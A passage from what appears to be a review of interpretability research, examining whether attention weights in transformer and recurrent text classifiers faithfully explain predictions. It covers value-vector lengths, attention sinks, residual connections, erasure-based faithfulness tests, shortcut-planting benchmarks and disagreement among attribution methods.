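| What each token supplies | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Effective attention of both rows | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Efficient attention of both rows | 0.548 | 0.490 | −0.038 | 1 |

One could repair the definition by choosing the smallest weights that are not negative and add up to 1. In the example, these are (0.89, 0.11, 0), which give "superb" no weight, although it supplied nearly everything under the first row in the table. Brunner and colleagues considered a version like this and thought it was unclear how to interpret it.

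All these projections depend only on the head's output and the value vectors, so they can't contain any information about how the head arrived at that output. Naim and Asher want unique weights so that they can say the prediction would have been different if the attention had been different. With efficient attention, a statement like this is true, but only because "different attention" then means "a different output from the head".

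The mistake about negative weights does not affect their experiments, but the experiments provide limited evidence. They used Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of network, not transformers. Replacing the attention weights with their projections hardly changed the predictions on any of four data sets, but this is guaranteed by construction, so the result mainly confirms that they computed the projection correctly.

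They also report that ordinary and adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient attention. On one of their measures, however, a weighted distance, the two differed by 0.15 on AG News and by 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups. The two need not agree exactly, because different sums of hidden states can lead to the same label.

Naim and Asher replaced every weight α with 1 − α to show that changing the efficient attention changes the prediction. The predictions moved by 0.06 to 0.18. But the new weights of a 179-token review add up to 178 instead of 1, and Naim and Asher don't mention rescaling them. A network that receives a weighted sum far outside its normal range will probably change its prediction whatever the weights mean.

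### Which weights can a head actually produce?

Brunner's proof considers only the second half of the computation, where the weights multiply the value vectors. The weights come from queries and keys, which restrict the weights that are possible. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that an alternative set of weights is relevant only if some queries and keys could have produced it.

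The three tokens illustrate this too. Suppose each token's key is also a single number. In the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), "decent" and "superb" have equal weights, so their keys must be equal, and every query will then give the two words equal weights. If each gets a weight of w, the output is 11w, which is 0.11 only if w is 0.01. The row (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) satisfies the equations, but no query could produce it unless the keys changed.

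In a real head, the table of scores QKᵀ can have at most as many independent rows as there are numbers in a key, normally 64. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how much this matters on a one-layer transformer that they had trained to classify IMDB reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices using Brunner's recipe. All of them required a table of scores with more than 64 independent rows, so the head couldn't have produced any of them.

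This is a gap in the earlier argument, but it doesn't prove the weights are unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their alternatives at random, and random matrices nearly always have as many independent rows as possible. A deliberate search might still find suitable alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are "more identifiable than we currently perceive" but not reliably unique.

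They also built transformers whose weights are easier to identify, either by shortening the keys or by lengthening the value vectors from 64 numbers to 512 and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them. On IMDB, the second change made the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With 64-number keys, the modified network was more accurate than the standard one on all ten classification data sets, scoring 0.877 against 0.803 on IMDB, for example. This is perhaps partly because it has more parameters. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the result may not hold for a model like BERT.

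Knowing that attention weights are unique would explain less about a model's output than the literature on identifiability sometimes suggests. If the separator token's value vector is tiny, the token contributes little, so a weight of 0.98 on it is just as misleading when no other row of attention weights could have produced the same output.

### Long and short value vectors

A more direct remedy is to look at the products that the head adds up. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues write a head's output for token i as

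yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),

where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the layer's output matrix has transformed it. They then replace the weight αᵢⱼ with the length of the vector αᵢⱼf(xⱼ). In the three-token example, this gives 0, 0.01 and 0.10 for one row and 0, 0.10 and 0.01 for the other, so it distinguishes the two cases that effective attention confuses.

In BERT, the correction is modest for most tokens and large for a few. Kobayashi and colleagues processed 992 Wikipedia passages and found that within a head, the length of the vector f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Length was also related to attention weight, most strongly for separator tokens. Their rank correlation was −0.69, so separators tended to have shorter vectors where they received more attention. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token,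 −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. As a result, the tokens that dominate BERT's heatmaps contribute rather little to its heads' outputs.

Common words also tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT seems to reduce the contribution of words like "the" through short value vectors rather than low attention weights. An attention heatmap can therefore make "the" look as important as an informative word.

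The problem also occurs in decoders. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low attention in GPT-2, a decoder, can have much longer value vectors than the others. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

Length is also an imperfect measure of contribution. If two tokens have value vectors that point in opposite directions, both can have large weighted lengths while their contributions cancel. A long vector may also point in a direction that doesn't affect the label. Even so, anyone who publishes a heatmap of a transformer could easily show weighted lengths alongside the weights, and a large discrepancy would be a clear warning against treating the weights as contributions.

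### Why separators and first tokens collect attention

A token that receives much attention but carries little meaning is called an attention sink. The sink is usually the separator token in BERT and tends to be the first token in decoders. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement by Barbero and colleagues that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3 405B goes to a marker at the beginning of the text.

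A sink can greatly affect a head's output even when it adds nothing to that output itself. If we removed the separator from the example and recomputed the softmax, "decent" and "superb" would have weights of 0.5 each, and the output would rise from 0.11 to 5.5. The separator's large weight keeps the output small. Deleting the separator's column from a heatmap and rescaling the others is therefore risky, because the two words would appear to receive half of the attention each, and readers couldn't tell that the head was contributing almost nothing.

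Researchers often call this a no-op ("no operation"). The weights in a row must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend to something. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, traces this explanation to earlier work, which pointed out that softmax can give a token a weight of exactly zero only if another token's score is infinitely higher. The network can more easily learn to direct the attention to a token with a tiny value vector.

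*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks can't be solved without an attention sink. In the paper's task, an attention layer must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If the layer put substantial weight on ordinary words at a position where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero, and the layer couldn't compute their average at the trigger. A layer with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the fixed first token at every position except the trigger.

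Ran-Milo also showed that attention without the sum-to-1 rule can do the same task with no sink, which is strong evidence that the rule causes the sink. The task is artificial, and the theorem concerns decoder-style attention layers without feed-forward steps, but heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but dormant on Wikipedia text.

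This explains why sinks exist, but not why the first token becomes one. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so each head's output for it is just its own value vector. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues tested whether this matters by forcing the 16th token of a text to attend only to itself. In Llama 2 7B, the share of heads that gave that token more than 30% of their attention on average rose from under 1% to 84%. The share also rose in the four other decoders they tested, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Changing the position information in the first token's key made little difference.

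The network's design and training also affect how common sinks are. For *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained decoders with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one thing at a time. They measured the share of heads with a sink, rather than the share of attention that sinks receive. In the standard version, 46% of heads had one. This fell to 4% when each head's vectors had 8 numbers instead of 128, presumably because there was too little room to keep the sink's key separate from the others. It fell to 13% when they trained the model only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of preceding text, which suggests that heads use sinks to ignore distant words. It fell to between 4% and 7% when each head had an explicit gate that could reduce its output depending on the current hidden state. The gated models predicted text about as well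 as the standard one, so a sink seems to be a makeshift gate that the network doesn't need when it has an explicit one.

Sink tokens often have massive activations, a few numbers in their hidden states that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues nearly eliminated these activations by changing the normalisation, but the sinks remained, so massive activations are not necessary for sinks. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks help cause massive activations, because sinks concentrate the training signal on one token and the network learns massive activations to dampen it.

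A sink also seems to take shape gradually. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the hidden states of decoders change in a characteristic way about two to three layers before the first token becomes a sink. When they altered the hidden states accordingly, after the current layer had computed its attention, later sinks became slightly weaker in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but stronger in GPT-OSS. The hidden states therefore influence the sinks, but no simple rule predicts whether a change will strengthen or weaken them.

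Only part of this research carries over to a BERT-style classifier. The weights in BERT's rows also have to add up to 1, so surplus attention still has to go somewhere. But BERT's first token can attend to every other token, so Kiya and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to it. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT uses the separator for surplus attention because it appears in every input. Kobayashi and colleagues found that heavily attended separators have short vectors, which fits this suggestion well.

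Some sinks do affect a head's output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads that attend mostly to the first token has very little effect. But Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, note that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output. Their detector of false statements, which works on decoders, relied mainly on such sinks, and they found that several spectral detectors also use sink scores implicitly. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) cites an experiment in which editing the sinks of an image-generating transformer changed the picture. A heatmap alone therefore doesn't show whether a dark column is a harmless sink; that also requires checking the length of its value vectors.

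### What bypasses the head

An attention matrix also leaves out everything that a token keeps from earlier layers through the residual connection. In the decoders that Sun and colleagues study, the table of hidden states after i steps is

Hᵢ₊₁ = H₁ + Σⱼ Fⱼ(norm(Hⱼ)),

where H₁ contains the original embeddings, each Fⱼ is an attention or feed-forward step, and "norm" is a normalisation of its input. The original embeddings are still in the sum at the end. BERT normalises after each addition, so its hidden states don't split up so neatly, but it copies earlier content forward in the same way.

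Suppose the token whose row we computed had a hidden state of 5 before the head added 0.11. About 98% of the new value, 5.11, then comes from the old one. The heatmap doesn't show this contribution. Its diagonal cell, where the token attends to itself, shows only how much of its own value vector the token receives through the head. A token can therefore have a diagonal weight near zero even though its new hidden state comes almost entirely from its old one.

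The gap between attention and contribution matters most for attention sinks. If a token attends mainly to a separator whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds little to the token, which passes to the next layer nearly unchanged. Someone reading the heatmap would think the token gets 98% of its information from the separator, when nearly all of it comes from the token's own earlier content.

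### Which word does a position stand for?

Above the first layer, attention goes to hidden states that mix information from several words. Brunner and colleagues measured how strong this mixing is in BERT, using 408 texts that averaged 58 tokens. For each hidden state, they computed its sensitivity to a small change in each input token, then divided each sensitivity by the total so that the shares add up to 1.

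The median share of the token at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The last figure is still about six times an equal share among the 58 tokens. That token usually remained the largest single influence, but in the last two layers another token had more influence at 30% of the positions. Much of the remaining influence came from nearby words, and the share of distant words grew in the later layers.

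So if the word "dull" appears under a column in a heatmap of the tenth layer, it only labels a position. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers in an attempt to trace the weights back to the words.

Brunner and colleagues also found that a simple linear transformation could identify which input token a last-layer hidden state belonged to 93% of the time, choosing among the tokens of the same text. But a hidden state can keep enough information to identify its word while most of its content comes from elsewhere, so a successful probe for word identity doesn't justify treating an attention weight on a position as a weight on a word.

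These shares are rough estimates because they come from gradients, which describe only small changes. Removing a word with a small share of the sensitivity could still make a large difference.

### One heatmap for every label

Like those in recurrent networks, a transformer's attention weights have no sign. The transformer also computes them before it scores the labels, so a given text has the same weights for every label.

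Suppose that a news classifier chooses between sport, business and politics for the headline "Bank sponsors cup final", and that one head in its last layer puts a weight of 0.5 on "cup" and 0.4 on "Bank". If we ignore the steps between this head and the label scores, token j contributes

αⱼ (wₖ · f(xⱼ))

to the score of label k, where wₖ is the row of the final matrix that belongs to that label. For "cup", the dot product might be 4 for sport and −2 for business, so the word adds 2 to one score and takes 1 from the other. For "Bank" it might be −1 and 3, which gives −0.4 and 1.2. The weights 0.5 and 0.4 are the same throughout. Someone who asks why the classifier chose sport gets the same heatmap as someone who asks why it didn't choose business, and "Bank" looks like an argument for sport although it counts against it.

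Kobayashi and colleagues' weighted lengths don't show whether a word counts for or against a label, because a length has no sign either. That requires the dot product of the word's weighted vector with the label's row in the classifier's weight matrix, or better, with the difference between two labels' rows. In the last layer this is easy to compute if one ignores the normalisation and the feed-forward step. In earlier layers it isn't, because every later layer can reverse a contribution's sign before it reaches the label.

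## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

One can test an explanation by changing the text and watching the prediction. This avoids the hard task of tracing a word's contribution through every later layer to the label. If a heatmap correctly highlights two words as the reason for a label, deleting them should make the network less confident in that label. Researchers call this an erasure test.

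### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined two widely used erasure scores in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English data sets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. For a text x, a predicted label y and a set of chosen words, the scores are

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without the chosen words)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | the chosen words alone).

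Suppose a classifier gives "slow but never dull" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", and a heatmap highlights "never dull". Without these two words, the probability falls to 0.55, so the comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. With only these two words, the probability is 0.90, so the sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means that the words are nearly sufficient.

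Both scores depend on how many words one chooses. For example, highlighting the whole text gives a perfect sufficiency of 0. DeYoung and colleagues therefore either chose as many tokens as people had marked on average, or averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also scored a random order of the words for comparison. On their film reviews, this gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.058 and an average sufficiency of 0.330, so a sufficiency of 0.3 there would be hardly better than chance.

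If deleting the highlighted words changes the prediction no more than deleting random ones, that is good evidence that the prediction didn't depend on them in particular. It isn't conclusive, because texts are often redundant. Suppose a heatmap highlights only "wonderful" in "witty, warm and wonderful". The network may stay just as confident without the word because the other two adjectives are enough. "Wonderful" would then have a comprehensiveness near zero even if the network did use it. Its sufficiency would probably be good, so it helps to report both scores.

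### Fragments the network never saw in training

The main objection to erasure tests is that they can give the classifier unnatural inputs. Erasing "never dull" leaves "slow but", and a classifier that has seen only complete reviews may react erratically to such a fragment. One then can't tell whether the probability fell to 0.55 because "never dull" was important or because the input was strange.

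*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) found a large effect of this kind in an image classifier. Replacing a random 90% of each picture's pixels with a constant colour cut the classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. Evidently the degraded pictures still contained most of the information, and the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

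Text classifiers have the same problem. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, by replacing every token with the mask token that such models use for hidden words. Classifiers with ordinary training then did worse than always guessing the most common label, which is the sensible guess when every word is hidden.

Unnatural inputs can also hide real differences between explanations. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested explanations of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed image patches in order of importance and averaged the network's confidence as they did so, which means a lower score is better. When they replaced the patches with black ones, the six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random order scored 0.355, so none of the explanations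 seemed any good. When they instead blocked attention to the removed patches, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512.

Networks can also react differently to fragments, which makes it harder to compare them. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, added a fairness penalty to the training of LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal texts. They explained its predictions with SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. The penalty made the sufficiency of these explanations worse in all five training runs, while classification performance stayed the same. A control penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The sufficiency score can't show whether SHAP became less faithful or the penalty only changed how LegalBERT handles short fragments.

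### Retraining after removal

To solve the problem, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). This method removes the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important from every training and test example, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. A better explanation should produce a larger drop in accuracy.

They checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the features as badly as possible, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in that order, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

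But ROAR tests a new network, not the one whose prediction needed explaining. If accuracy stays high, the explanation may be wrong, or the remaining words may contain the same information as the removed ones. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is stronger evidence, because the removed inputs were then very likely informative to the original network.

This seems too optimistic. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) gives a counterexample. In essence, each input consists of two coin flips, and the correct label is always the first flip. Half of the networks rely on the first flip and half, mistakenly, on the second. A faithful explanation marks the flip that each network relies on. For half of the networks, ROAR then removes the second flip, and a new network can still learn the label perfectly from the first. An "explanation" that always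 marks the first flip, without examining any network, scores better because ROAR then always removes the flip that determines the label. ROAR therefore mainly measures whether the marked inputs are informative about the label, and a network may rely on other inputs.

Song and colleagues found a similar effect in real image classifiers. A common kind of blur improved a heatmap's ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network. The shape of the removed area seems to cause this. On bird photographs, retrained networks were 71% accurate when half the pixels were missing at random, but only 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same area was missing. Highlighting whole phrases instead of scattered words might improve ROAR scores for text in the same way, but Song and colleagues tested only images.

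### Training the classifier to accept gaps

Madsen and colleagues avoid the second network by including masked texts when they fine-tune the classifier. They leave half of the examples in each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each of the others. Masked text then resembles what the classifier was trained on. On 16 data sets, this didn't reduce its performance on complete texts.

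One way to test an explanation is to mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, compute the explanation again for the masked text, and repeat with the next 10%. The explanation counts as faithful if the classifier performs worse than it does with random masking. Computing the explanation again at each step accounts for words that support the same classification. In a positive review, for example, once "wonderful" is masked, a good method should give "witty" and "warm" higher scores.

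They also used a statistical test to check whether the masked texts still resembled the texts the network was trained on. The masked texts often failed this test after ordinary fine-tuning but nearly always passed after masked fine-tuning. The test can detect a mismatch, but passing it doesn't prove that there is none.

This is probably the best erasure test for someone who is about to train a classifier. It is of little use for a classifier already in use, because fine-tuning that classifier again would produce a different network. The test also favors explanation methods that work by masking words. These ranked as the most faithful, partly because the training had made masking reliable.

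*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea on a much larger scale, to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model learns during training how to interpret missing tokens, so a text with tokens deleted is still the kind of input it was trained on.

### Planting the answer

One can avoid much of this difficulty by building data for which the right explanation is known in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) copied texts from three English data sets, inserted artificial tokens, and let these tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, any copied text containing "#0" has label 0 and any containing "#1" has label 1, regardless of the rest of the text. In a second version, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is also present. In a third,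 both tokens appear and the first one determines the label.

They added these examples to the original training data, making it 20% larger, and trained BERT and LSTM classifiers on the mixture. Before testing any explanation, they checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On new texts containing it, all of them were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained without the shortcut were 50% accurate, no better than chance. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, and a faithful explanation should rank them first.

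Bastings and colleagues tested three kinds of gradient-based explanation and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on many copies of the text with random words missing. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even at finding simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Details that papers seldom discuss, such as whether a vector of zeros or a mask token represents "no information", could make a large difference.

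If a method misses a token that entirely determines the label, such as "#0", nobody should trust it to find subtler influences in the same network. Finding that token doesn't show that the method is faithful on ordinary reviews, which have no single decisive token. The method may still be wrong about "slow but never dull", where the effect of "dull" depends on "never".

More recent work has used the same idea to check the tests themselves. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features extracted from inside a network. It first inserts a sentiment word into a text and checks that the measured output moves in the right direction, because otherwise no later result about faithfulness would be meaningful. It then tests whether SHAP gives higher scores to features whose values changed when the word was inserted than to features whose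 values did not.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no token or position deserved more credit than any other. Six explanation methods nevertheless consistently gave some tokens or positions more credit than others. On one set of punctuation sequences, the plain gradient method had a position bias of 0.44 in BERT, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for the other methods.

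Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for all six methods, so neither score showed which was the most biased. This makes sense, because if a network has learned nothing, its prediction hardly changes whatever one deletes. Kamp and colleagues suggest treating such scores as a warning about the network instead. Sufficiency also needs careful interpretation, since a score of zero would normally count as excellent.

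### Randomising the weights

Another check takes much less computation and involves no deletions. It replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers and computes the explanation for the same text again. If the heatmap looks much the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. According to Poolpol and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for images and found that some explanations were insensitive to the network's parameters or to the labels in its training data. For instance, a heatmap that mostly traces the outlines of objects would look convincing for any network.

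The equivalent for text would be a method that always highlights rare words or adjectives. It would produce plausible heatmaps of film reviews even for an untrained network, and this check would expose it.

A method can easily pass a test that only checks whether its explanation changes when the model's parameters are randomized. A method that assigned scores at random would pass, because its heatmap would change every time. Attention weights should also pass, since random query and key matrices would give different weights. Passing wouldn't show whether the attention weights had anything to do with the predicted label.

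### Does the score have the right sign?

An explanation is also wrong if it presents "slow" as a reason for calling "slow but wonderful" positive. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turned this into a simple test. Take the word with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and compute

ΔC = p(y | x) − p(y | x without the word).

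The explanation fails on this text if the word's score and ΔC, the drop in probability when the word is removed, have opposite signs. For example, suppose "slow" has the largest score, 0.6, and removing it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.97. Then ΔC is −0.07, so the explanation fails.

An attention heatmap has no signs, so it fails whenever the most attended word counted against the label. Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods and found that raw attention was among the worst. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which has a sign, helped a great deal. However, their text classifiers were LSTMs and convolutional networks, and their transformers answered questions about pictures.

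They also found that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two other common measures failed to detect these errors. One reason is that erasure tests usually remove several words together. If a heatmap highlights "slow" and "wonderful", removing both may greatly reduce the network's confidence, which gives a good comprehensiveness score even though "slow" counted against the prediction.

The sign test is a useful addition but weak by itself. It examines only one word per text, and even random signs would be right about half the time if the words were equally likely to count for and against the label. It also depends on removing the word, which can leave an incomplete phrase. Removing "dull" from "slow but never dull" leaves "slow but never", and the sign of ΔC then depends on how the network scores this fragment. Liu and colleagues averaged results over three ways of removing a word, which reduces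 the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### When the tests disagree

These tests are imperfect, and they often favour different explanations. In five of their experiments, DeYoung and colleagues used BERT followed by an LSTM with an attention layer. In four of these, ranking words by gradient gave better comprehensiveness than ranking them by attention, but worse sufficiency. The differences in sufficiency were at most 0.015, so this disagreement may not mean much. LIME was best on both measures in all five experiments, but it had an advantage because it gets its scores by removing words, as both measures do.

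Madsen and colleagues report a larger reversal on bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering task. They compared their test with an earlier version of ROAR that also recomputes the explanation at each step. Their score is the extra performance lost compared with random masking, as a percentage of the extra loss from masking everything immediately. Integrated gradients, in the table, averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

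| Explanation method | Network trained on masked text | Retraining after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient × input | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 98.3 | 42.0 |

Integrated gradients ranks first in one test, though its lead is within the margin of error, and last in the other, where it is clearly behind the plain gradient. Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect because the two tests use different networks. Still, anyone choosing an explanation method based on one test would want to know the results of the other.

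Research on images has found the same problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six methods depended on which value replaced the deleted pixels. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately absurd heatmap called Fake-CAM that scored better than leading methods on existing measures. A good score on those measures is therefore not enough to show that a heatmap is faithful. For language models, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also calls the consistency of faithfulness measures questionable.

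*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tries to resolve the conflict by proving that one set of scores can be optimal on ten measures at once. But the proof assumes that a single set of scores can have sums that match the effects of deleting words as closely as possible for every collection of word sets. Such scores may not exist when words can substitute for one another.

Take the negative review "awful acting, terrible plot, slow pace". Suppose deleting only "awful" or only "terrible" leaves the probability of "negative" unchanged, because the other word is enough, but deleting both lowers it by 0.6. Deleting "slow" lowers it by 0.1, whether or not "awful" is still there. "Slow" then needs a higher score than "terrible", because deleting it alone has a larger effect. But deleting "awful" and "terrible" has a larger effect than deleting "awful" and "slow", so "terrible" needs the higher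 score. No assignment of one number per word can satisfy both requirements.

Tests can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake, because "this word mattered" can mean several things. Sarpong and Commey cite a related theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. One should therefore decide what to claim before choosing a test. One should report comprehensiveness to support a claim that the network needed "never dull", and sufficiency to support a claim that these words were enough. Either score needs a comparison with random words and a description of how words were removed, preferably with results for more than one removal method. Deleting words is the wrong test for a claim about an attention head, because it changes the input to every head at once.

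## How do attention-based explanations fare in transformer text classifiers?

In transformer classifiers, raw attention weights usually identify influential words better than chance but not as well as SHAP. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) measured this on three BERT classifiers in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. Two classified film reviews by sentiment, one using single sentences (SST-2) and the other whole reviews (IMDb), and the third classified news stories by topic (AG News).

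They averaged the classification token's row of attention weights over all layers and heads and ranked the words by the result. They then measured comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). For both measures, they replaced the missing words with mask tokens and averaged the scores over several shares of the text, up to half.

| Ranking of the words | SST-2: compr. | SST-2: suff. | IMDb: compr. | IMDb: suff. | AG News: compr. | AG News: suff. |
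|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Raw attention | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

They also checked how often the classifier kept its original label when it could see only 20% of the tokens. On SST-2, the F1 score was 0.630 when those tokens were chosen at random, 0.735 when they were the most attended ones and 0.873 when they were the ones SHAP ranked highest.

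All three tests mask words, which probably favours SHAP because it also computes its scores by masking words. Attention's lead over the random order is harder to dismiss, since both were tested with the same masks, but a random order is easy to beat.

A transformer may not need learned attention weights to classify film reviews. *Order in the Court* reports results for DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT, with every attention head weighting all tokens equally. Its accuracy was 0.879 on IMDb, against 0.890 with normal attention, and 0.823 against 0.842 on SST-2. The difference was much larger on MNLI, a natural language inference data set where the model has to compare two sentences. Accuracy there was 0.599 with equal weights and 0.779 with normal ones. The film review results are a reason not to expect an attention heatmap to explain much about a sentiment classification, though,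 as with the LSTMs, they don't prove that the normal model makes no use of its attention weights on film reviews.

### The other methods disagree too

Researchers could compare attention in LSTMs with scores that mostly agreed with one another, but they can't do this with transformers. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely and colleagues ranked the words of 500 texts from each of five data sets, using an attention-based method and five others: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's internal values with those for a neutral input) and two approximations of SHAP.

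The average Kendall's tau among the five other methods, leaving out pairs that share an algorithm, was 0.43 for the LSTMs and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Attention's average tau with these methods hardly changed, at 0.18 for the LSTMs and 0.17 for DistilBERT. So in DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed with one another. Even the two approximations of SHAP, which are meant to estimate the same quantity, had a tau of only 0.04 for DistilBERT on SST-2, compared with 0.81 for the LSTMs.

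These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because tau counts every pair of words, including pairs whose order is unimportant. For one SST-2 sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet their average tau was 0.01. But Neely and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues, who found widespread disagreement even when they compared only the top few words.

These results support Neely and colleagues' objection to using agreement between methods as a test, but their proposed alternative is less convincing. They suggest trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition for the task, which selects for plausible explanations rather than faithful ones. *Order in the Court*, an earlier version of the same work, recommended diagnostic tests of the explanations, which is better advice.

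### One text, 784 heatmaps

"Raw attention" can mean many things in a transformer. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) lists the common ways to turn the attention matrices into one score per token. One can average the heads of each layer, multiply them, or pick one, and do the same with the layers. One can then take the classification token's row or column from the resulting matrix, or the average or maximum of each column. For BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, this makes (2 + 12) × (2 + 12) × 4 = 784 possible heatmaps of the same text.

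Mylonas and colleagues propose to choose among them separately for each text, using a faithfulness score. They replace one token at a time with the token for unknown words and record how the label's probability changes. The change counts in the heatmap's favour if it has the direction that the token's score implies, and against it otherwise. For a text of S tokens, the heatmap's score is

(1/S) Σ vᵢ / rᵢ,

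where vᵢ is the change for token i, with a plus or minus sign accordingly, and rᵢ is the token's rank in the heatmap. Mistakes about highly ranked tokens therefore cost the most.

They tested this on seven data sets with BERT and DistilBERT. The table shows three of the BERT results. The "human" columns show how well each method ranks the words that people marked as reasons for the label, with 1 being a perfect score.

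| Method | Hate speech: faithfulness | Hate speech: human | Film reviews: faithfulness | Film reviews: human | Inference: faithfulness | Inference: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.180 | 0.296 | 0.011 | 0.139 | 0.292 | 0.477 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.487 | 0.391 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.277 | 0.446 |
| Attention, plain average | 0.455 | 0.366 | 0.132 | 0.176 | 0.246 | 0.411 |
| Attention, one choice per data set | 0.465 | 0.374 | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.453 | 0.510 |
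| Attention, one choice per text | 0.528 | 0.369 | 0.242 | 0.188 | 0.636 | 0.500 |

The plain average does surprisingly well here. Its mean rank across all the data sets was slightly better than LIME's and somewhat worse than that of integrated gradients. LIME had done best in DeYoung and colleagues' comparisons, so its poor result here is another sign that such rankings depend heavily on the set-up.

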